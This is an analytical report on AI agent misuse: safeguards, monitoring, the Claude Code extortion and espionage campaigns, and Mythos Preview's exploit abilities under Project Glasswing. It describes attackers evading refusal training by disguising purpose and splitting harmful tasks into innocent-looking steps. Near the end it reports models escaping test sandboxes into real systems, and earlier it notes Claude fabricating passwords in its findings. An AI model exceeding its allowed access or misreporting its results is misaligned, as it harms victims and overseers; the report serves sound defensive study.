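Usage limits also restrict the scale of misuse. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, Plus subscribers could start 40 tasks a month, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could start 400. These limits are high enough for household errands but too low for a large spam campaign, although a spammer can open more accounts. In its May 2025 update to Operator, OpenAI included rate limits among the measures against large-scale abuse.

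Watch mode and confirmations depend on a person sitting at the screen. In March 2025 OpenAI began letting selected developers build Operator's model into their own programs, and a dishonest developer could write a program that approves every step. OpenAI warned that this access could allow spam or fraud in greater volume.

Some limits designed for problems that honest users face also restrict dishonest users. A terminal that can only download approved material is of little use for attacking a server, and this limit works without anyone having to guess the user's intentions. But it is crude, and also stops an honest programmer from using the terminal to send data to a website.

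Intentions are easier to judge from many actions than from one. A person who asks an agent to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell them apart. A language model summarised each interaction with Anthropic's computer-use feature, then summarised those summaries, usually for one user at a time, and rated the potential harm. Staff checked the worrying cases against the original records before warning or banning anyone. Human reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to show whether harm had occurred.

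The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically mentioned them. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues had seen by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This suggests that Anthropic's early release did little harm, but the model was also too clumsy for most crimes. Later agents are far more capable, so their developers cannot rely much on that record.

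OpenAI also reviewed accounts. Before launch, it tested its enforcement process for biological threats on two days of red-team traffic. The process sent every active tester to human reviewers, who banned them all. The result was encouraging, but people who spend their working day trying to extract dangerous information are easier to spot than someone who asks a few careful questions a week.

### How often agents comply with harmful tasks

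OpenAI's refusal rates look good partly because most of the tests use requests that are fairly obviously harmful. An attacker can divide a harmful task into steps that each seem reasonable. To steal a customer database, for example, an attacker might ask the agent to find the database settings, export a table, compress the file and upload it to a backup address.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with tasks of this kind. Each task had a harmful goal but was made up of steps that looked legitimate on their own, and the agent had to recognise where they were leading and stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, failed 73.63% of the time when it ran on Qwen3-Coder, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's own models, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude complies. It also doesn't account for the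 account monitoring that a company can add to a hosted service. The result does show that putting a model inside a well-known product doesn't make the model safe.

Some recent benchmarks that sound similar test whether agents notice danger. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) contains 300 tasks in which the user's instructions are innocent. In 53% of them, the danger comes from the surroundings, such as a phishing page or a malicious pop-up. *SEAM* (2026) tests whether an agent can combine two harmless-looking facts to recognise an everyday hazard, such as a clash between two medicines. A high failure rate on either benchmark would not mean that agents readily obey criminals, but it would still be relevant to misuse, because a criminal who hides his purpose relies on the agent not noticing the harm.

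These differences make a single compliance rate meaningless. *SEAM* avoids comparing absolute rates across benchmarks because they cover different harms. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, agents refused about 90% or more of openly forbidden tasks, while the AgentHazard result shows how badly an agent can do when the harm is spread over several steps. Neither result measures how often the leading agents of late 2026 would help a determined criminal. To answer that, the agents' developers would need to publish results on disguised tasks.

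### What the agents of late 2026 have kept

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which handles longer tasks and has its own browser running on OpenAI's computers. This browser had tighter limits at first. It could not sign in to websites or make payments at launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's cloud browser allowlisting*, a guide to help site owners recognise and allow the agent's signed requests. By August 2026, users could stay signed in to sites between tasks, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*.

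OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent is still designed to ask before making a payment, confirming a booking or taking any other action that would be hard to reverse. OpenAI has also added a permission for each new website. Users can let ChatGPT approve sites that seem safe. They can also allow every site, but OpenAI advises against that. Passwords entered in the secure sign-in form go straight to the browser without being shown to the model. Another model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing.

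ChatGPT agent no longer appears to require constant supervision. A user can start a task and turn off their phone, and the agent keeps working until it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. This makes it much more useful, since few people want to watch it fill in forms. It also removes a small obstacle that watch mode posed to running several agents at once.

OpenAI went further in September 2026 with dots, assistants that keep working between conversations. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts. The custom rules don't protect against a user who wants to do harm. The separate check could stop such a user if it judges whether the action is harmful as well as whether the user wanted it.

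Since 2 December, dots have been able to use saved passwords to log in to websites. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. This gives an honest user fewer chances to notice a mistake and interrupts a thief with stolen passwords less often.

Anthropic has also reduced how often Claude asks users for approval. Claude's side panel in Chrome now approves actions automatically by default. Anthropic says Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user's approval, though users can choose to review every action. People who would otherwise click "yes" without reading may lose little. But a web page that misleads Claude about what an action will do may also mislead it about whether to ask for approval.

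## Cyberattacks carried out with Claude Code, and what attackers have used since

As of February 2025, the worst misuse Anthropic had found of its computer-use feature was a small amount of advertising spam. By that summer, a criminal was using another of its agents, Claude Code, to break into the networks of healthcare providers and government bodies as part of an extortion campaign. Claude Code works in a terminal, where it can write software and run commands, and anyone could sign up for it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described the extortion campaign in August. In November, its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a spying campaign.

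| | Extortion | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal, apparently working alone | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state with high confidence |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations | About 30, with a handful of successful break-ins |
| Claude's share of the work | Anthropic gave no percentage | 80 to 90% of the hands-on work |
| How Anthropic detected it | Anthropic did not explain | The sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September |
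| How long it ran | About a month | Start unknown; Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting it |
| What Anthropic changed | Banned the accounts, began building a classifier and a second detection method for this kind of attack | Banned the accounts, improved its hacking classifiers, began work on earlier detection |

### The extortion campaign

The criminal chose targets because they were vulnerable. Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to reach their office networks from home, found weak ones and helped the criminal get in. Once inside, it collected passwords and copied medical, financial and government records. It also disguised malware to get past antivirus software.

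This criminal threatened to publish victims' files, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt them. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, then wrote ransom notes that mentioned the victim's finances and the regulators who might punish it. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not report whether anybody paid.

It is unclear how independently Claude worked. Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said it was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview that OODA Loop quotes. Three months later, Anthropic said that people were still closely directing the work in the same case. These accounts can both be true if Claude carried out every stage on the criminal's orders. The timing is also unclear. The Hacker News (2025) put the campaign in July, while Anthropic's November report dated the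 findings to June.

### The espionage campaign

The spies were better organised. They built a system that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code at once. The human operators chose the targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes so another operator could take over.

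According to Anthropic, people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve a break-in or decide what to steal. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The hacking tools were mostly free software that security testers use every day. But Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its findings.

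Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain the calculation. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how much more the attackers could do with Claude than without it. An ordinary network scanner also does nearly all the scanning. A well-funded state group could probably have broken into some of these targets without Claude, though nobody outside the group knows how many.

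Outside researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same attacker. A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands in total at the peak, often several per second.

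The criticism about missing evidence is fair. Anthropic said it had given information to the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but this did not help anyone else check its account. The company also had a commercial interest in the story, since it went on to recommend AI for cyber defence. But it also discussed how Claude had made up passwords, which a company inventing a success story would be unlikely to emphasise. The campaign very probably happened, but how much of the work Claude did is much less certain. Anthropic's later reports contain more that outsiders can check, including indicators of compromise, malware names and some attackers' aliases.

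### What Anthropic had and had not foreseen

Misuse of this kind had been expected in general terms. In May 2025, the month Claude Code became generally available, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a forecast for the years to 2027 that AI tools were highly likely to give more governments and criminals the ability to break into computers. However, Anthropic's strictest new safeguards that month were against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August, Anthropic predicted that attacks like the extortion campaign would become more common, and within weeks it detected the espionage campaign. In November, it said it had expected progress, but that the speed, at such a scale, stood out.

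The spies already knew how to hack, and Claude mainly let them do more of it. Safety cases of the kind that Clymer and colleagues proposed concentrate on novices, who need the model to teach them something. That usual picture of the attacker was wrong, or at least incomplete. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the risk an attacker poses now depends on how well they organise AI agents, and that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

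Anthropic had also trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but this didn't stop either attacker. Both misrepresented their purpose, and the spies' individual tasks looked legitimate. Such tasks can serve attack or defense, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic later introduced identity checks for security professionals.

Monitoring worked better because the spies' sustained activity exposed them, though several break-ins had succeeded by then. The extortion campaign hit all 17 known victims in about a month, the same amount of time that Clymer and colleagues would give a developer to repair its safeguards.

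Anthropic kept Claude Code available, arguing that the abilities the spies had exploited are also crucial for defence and noting that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the attack. It did not publish how many legitimate security tests its improved classifiers block, so outsiders cannot tell how much the response hindered honest users.

### The method spreads

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the spies' method. The spies built their own framework, the software that directs a model through an attack, but anyone can now download a ready-made one.

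One of the groups, a Russian espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware. When the products detected it, the agents modified the malware and retested it until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and this automation could make that much less effective.

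Other attackers wanted money. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

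The affiliates also stole API keys, the credentials that let a company's programs use an AI model. An attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A know-your-customer check would not have prevented this, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer. The developer can still notice that the customer's account has started being used for attacks, but it has to be careful about banning the account, because a ban would also cut off the customer.

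None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, which includes the model it withheld in April 2026. Anthropic says the extra safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to help attackers. The absence of cases is encouraging but weak evidence for this, because the models were available for only part of the period and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

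### What developers can see

An AI developer can read an attacker's instructions, follow the agent's work step by step and sometimes watch the attacker plan the next crime. Victims and police rarely see an attack in such detail. For example, the espionage report shows where people still made the decisions, which nobody could have learned from the traces left in a victim's network.

Anthropic can observe misuse only on its own servers. It believes its cases reflect how criminals use other companies' leading models too, which is plausible, but it has no access to those companies' records. If a banned attacker switches to a competitor's model or a downloaded one, the ban will look like a success in Anthropic's figures even though the attacks continue.

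The published cases are not a representative sample either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report and that they "aren't typical misuse". They show what attackers can do with Claude but not how often they do it.

In the broader study of 832 banned accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But one person can open several accounts, and careful attackers may never be banned. If bans doubled next year, that could mean twice as much misuse or better detection.

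The reports can therefore help developers estimate misuse before the next release, mostly by correcting assumptions about how attackers work. Developers can build tests around the tasks, division of labour and speed seen in real cases, but the reports don't show how many attackers there are.

### The autumn of 2026

On 3 November 2026, the chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

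Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This may be compatible with the earlier statement, which seems to be about the large number of newly discovered flaws, because these attacks exploited weaknesses that were already well known.

Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers were using frameworks designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. A developer whose service is being resold can at least look for suspicious traffic and close the accounts, but it can't see anything when an attacker runs an open model on their own computer.

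Many attackers get by with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, according to Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted by Johnson. He says the company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

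Newer open models are considerably better. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, was competitive with leading American models on structured security tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Of the frameworks attackers used, Artex, an open-source program for automated security testing, worried the authorities most. Criminals and other attackers had been using it since at least August 2026, according to a November FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

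The developer of Artex removed the original code from the internet in October, after reports of its misuse. By then other people had copied and adapted it, and a commercial version was available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the public internet, and the total number of installations was probably much higher.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI.) The FBI did not name the attackers or the agencies they targeted, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity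 agency CISA said it had responded to numerous attacks that used automated AI tools.

These warnings have the opposite weakness to a developer's report, because investigators can see that somebody attacked a network but often have to infer that AI was involved. The FBI's signs of AI use include very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. An attacker can disguise some of these traces, and conventional automated tools are fast too. Investigators also can't tell from these signs which model the attacker used, or therefore whether a particular company's release contributed.

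It is also unclear how much of the extra work for defenders comes from AI. Some security companies are turning clients away because they can't handle the rise in attacks (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). AI is reportedly the cause, but not every company agrees.

Still, the NCSC, the FBI, CISA and CrowdStrike all describe the same change, and it fits what Anthropic saw on its own servers, so the increase is most likely real. Its size is unknown because none of these organisations has published a count of AI-assisted attacks that can be compared with earlier years.

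The NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In the uplift model, this would mainly increase the number of attempts. A developer that tested only whether its model could invent new attacks would have missed most of this autumn's problem.

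Because the weaknesses are old, organisations can do a lot to protect themselves. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. The frameworks also generate a lot of traffic, which makes them easy to detect for now, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be quieter.

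## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected defenders only

Most of the attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 exploited well-known weaknesses. Earlier that year, Anthropic was worried about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make it generally available. Only members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, would get it, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

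Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model not on general sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

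### What Anthropic found before the release

A flaw in a program does no harm until somebody exploits it. This usually requires an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to crash the program, steal data or take control. Writing an exploit is often harder than finding the flaw.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model for both skills. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview and asked it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded trivial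 ones.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, almost always without human help after the first instruction. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where each reported range ended but not where it began. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat the number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

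Mythos Preview was also much better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of its exploits gave an ordinary user of a Linux computer complete control of the machine. Writing it took the agent less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

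Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call this skill one of the main reasons for the restricted release. The public benchmarks available in April were too easy to measure it, so Anthropic made its decision on internal tests and on flaws the model had found in real software. Academic researchers published two harder benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, over the next few weeks:

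| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine (internal) | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points (internal) | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: successful exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that let the model run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

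The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious page can do, so the 181 exploits would not have worked as they stood on an ordinary user's browser. The ExploitBench result is more worrying because that test kept the equivalent protection for the JavaScript engine switched on.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's new hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had not set out to train a hacking model. A month earlier, it had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A developer who expected the next model to be only slightly better at hacking would have been badly wrong, and other developers may be surprised in the same way.

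Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints so it could later prove it had known about some of them.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's reasoning began with the fact that both attackers and defenders can benefit from searching for software flaws. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them heavily. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, but attackers could benefit first if developers release models carelessly. An exploit is useful as soon as it works, whereas a fix protects people only after a maintainer has written and tested it and users have installed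 it.

Safeguards might have allowed a wider release, but Anthropic had none that it trusted. It planned to test new ones on a less dangerous Opus model first. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, the flaws would have remained for the next company with a similar model to find. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have such a model within 6 to 12 months.

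A head start therefore helps only to the extent that people use it to repair software. At the launch, Anthropic warned that defending the world's systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. On that timeline, Glasswing could cover only part of the work. The announcement includes no estimate of how much harm a general release would do, though the safety case described earlier would have required one.

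### Tests by AISI and Epoch AI

AISI tested an early version of the model before the launch. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

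AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, involving industrial systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos Preview.

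Nobody defended these simulated networks, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended organisations by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Two months after the launch, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because they looked at results for the early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both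 models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Twenty-one major organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

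The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage to defenders may be fewer false alarms, because it can test whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it.

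Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in the skill most useful to attackers, which supports Anthropic's decision to withhold it from the public. But if older models could find most of the flaws, defenders outside Glasswing depended less on Anthropic's permission than the announcement suggested. Carlini and colleagues themselves advised these defenders to start searching for flaws with public models immediately.

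### Thousands of flaws, few recorded fixes

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of fixes into a release.

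In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic did not name them, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identified two, Netskope and Rubrik, from its own sources. Each organisation had to meet security requirements, because every new member gives attackers another set of credentials to steal. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with automatic blocking. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a tiered programme for security professionals.

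Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and by late May had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduced it, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, either after these steps or directly, and maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

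By November the backlog was far larger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck showing that Anthropic had 37,966 findings but had listed only 7,349 in its public ledger. Of the listed findings, 4,866 were with maintainers and still open, 217 were fixed, 193 were waiting to be reported, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

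Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes Glasswing look worse than it was, because most of the findings were unchecked candidates. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger also covers only open-source software. It omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

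Anthropic's counts of fixes also disagree. In September, Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the reported open-source flaws by the ledger's count or 12% by EconoTimes' figure, so most were still open after nearly eight months.

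The severity of the flaws is also uncertain. In April, security contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. But among the findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers usually know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though they may also tend to play down problems in their own work.

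Checking reports was the main bottleneck, so in October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner that gives them unreviewed findings. This shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Curl's lead maintainer had received 45 reports by early November. After the first 34, he had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided.

### Who was protected and for how long

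The launch partners were mostly very large companies, several of which sell security products. They received free use of a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic defends this by saying that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the members added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with such companies was reasonable, because a fix in Windows or Firefox also protects users who have no connection to Glasswing.

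But their customers benefit only when they install the fixes. Given a public notice of a fixed flaw and the code change that fixed it, Mythos Preview could produce a working exploit without human help. An attacker with a similar model can therefore learn from each fix where to look, and a small hospital that updates its computers twice a year could be worse off for a while. SecurityPal (2026), a company that handles security reviews, argues that Glasswing creates thousands of dangerous gaps between discovery and repair. The flaws existed before Anthropic found them, but more people now know about them.

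Organisations outside the programme also had to use weaker tools. About 200 organisations had access after June, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. It offered the others a scanning product based on its public models, which customers used to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. This also explains much of the contrast between Glasswing's corporate partners and open-source projects.

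Garrity wondered whether the programme was an overhyped marketing campaign. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and Anthropic planned to charge members once their credits ran out. He found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. However, a successful defence programme would also result in few exploited flaws, and VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about vulnerabilities. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review support Anthropic's main claim about exploits, but the claims about the number and severity of flaws are weaker.

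The head start was probably shorter than Anthropic had hoped, though how short depends on the test. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was already ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, higher than Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests and then let anyone download them.

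In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

That was not yet true in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, rated that month's best downloadable model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Even GLM-5.3's high score doesn't prove that it matched Mythos Preview, because CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws from a description, and causing a crash counts as success. Epoch AI considers the benchmark practically exhausted.

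AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that downloadable models trailed comparable closed ones by four to seven months. If the same lag applied, downloadable models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, or somewhat later because it was so far ahead of the trend. Four to seven months was enough time for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but not for most open-source maintainers to deal with theirs.

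Other people have begun to find the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details. The shorter deadline is a sensible response to rediscovery, but it puts more pressure on the volunteers who had asked Anthropic to slow down.

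### Keeping stronger models for internal use

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI each had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

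Keeping the model for internal use only would be more restrictive than Glasswing. Outside defenders could not search their own software with the strongest model and would depend on the products or findings the company chose to share. Outside testing would also become harder. AISI could examine Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access, and curl's maintainers could contradict Anthropic's severity ratings because they received its reports. If a model never left the company, fewer people could notice such mistakes.

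An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Events in July support the spokesperson's point. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models reached the internet during these tests and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. These were failures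 of testing and control rather than misuse, and a list of approved customers would not have prevented them.

Limiting a model to internal use keeps out customers with bad intentions, but a dishonest employee or a thief who copies the model remains a danger. EconoTimes reported that by late November Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models.

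## Claude Fable 5: public release with automated blocking, and its suspension

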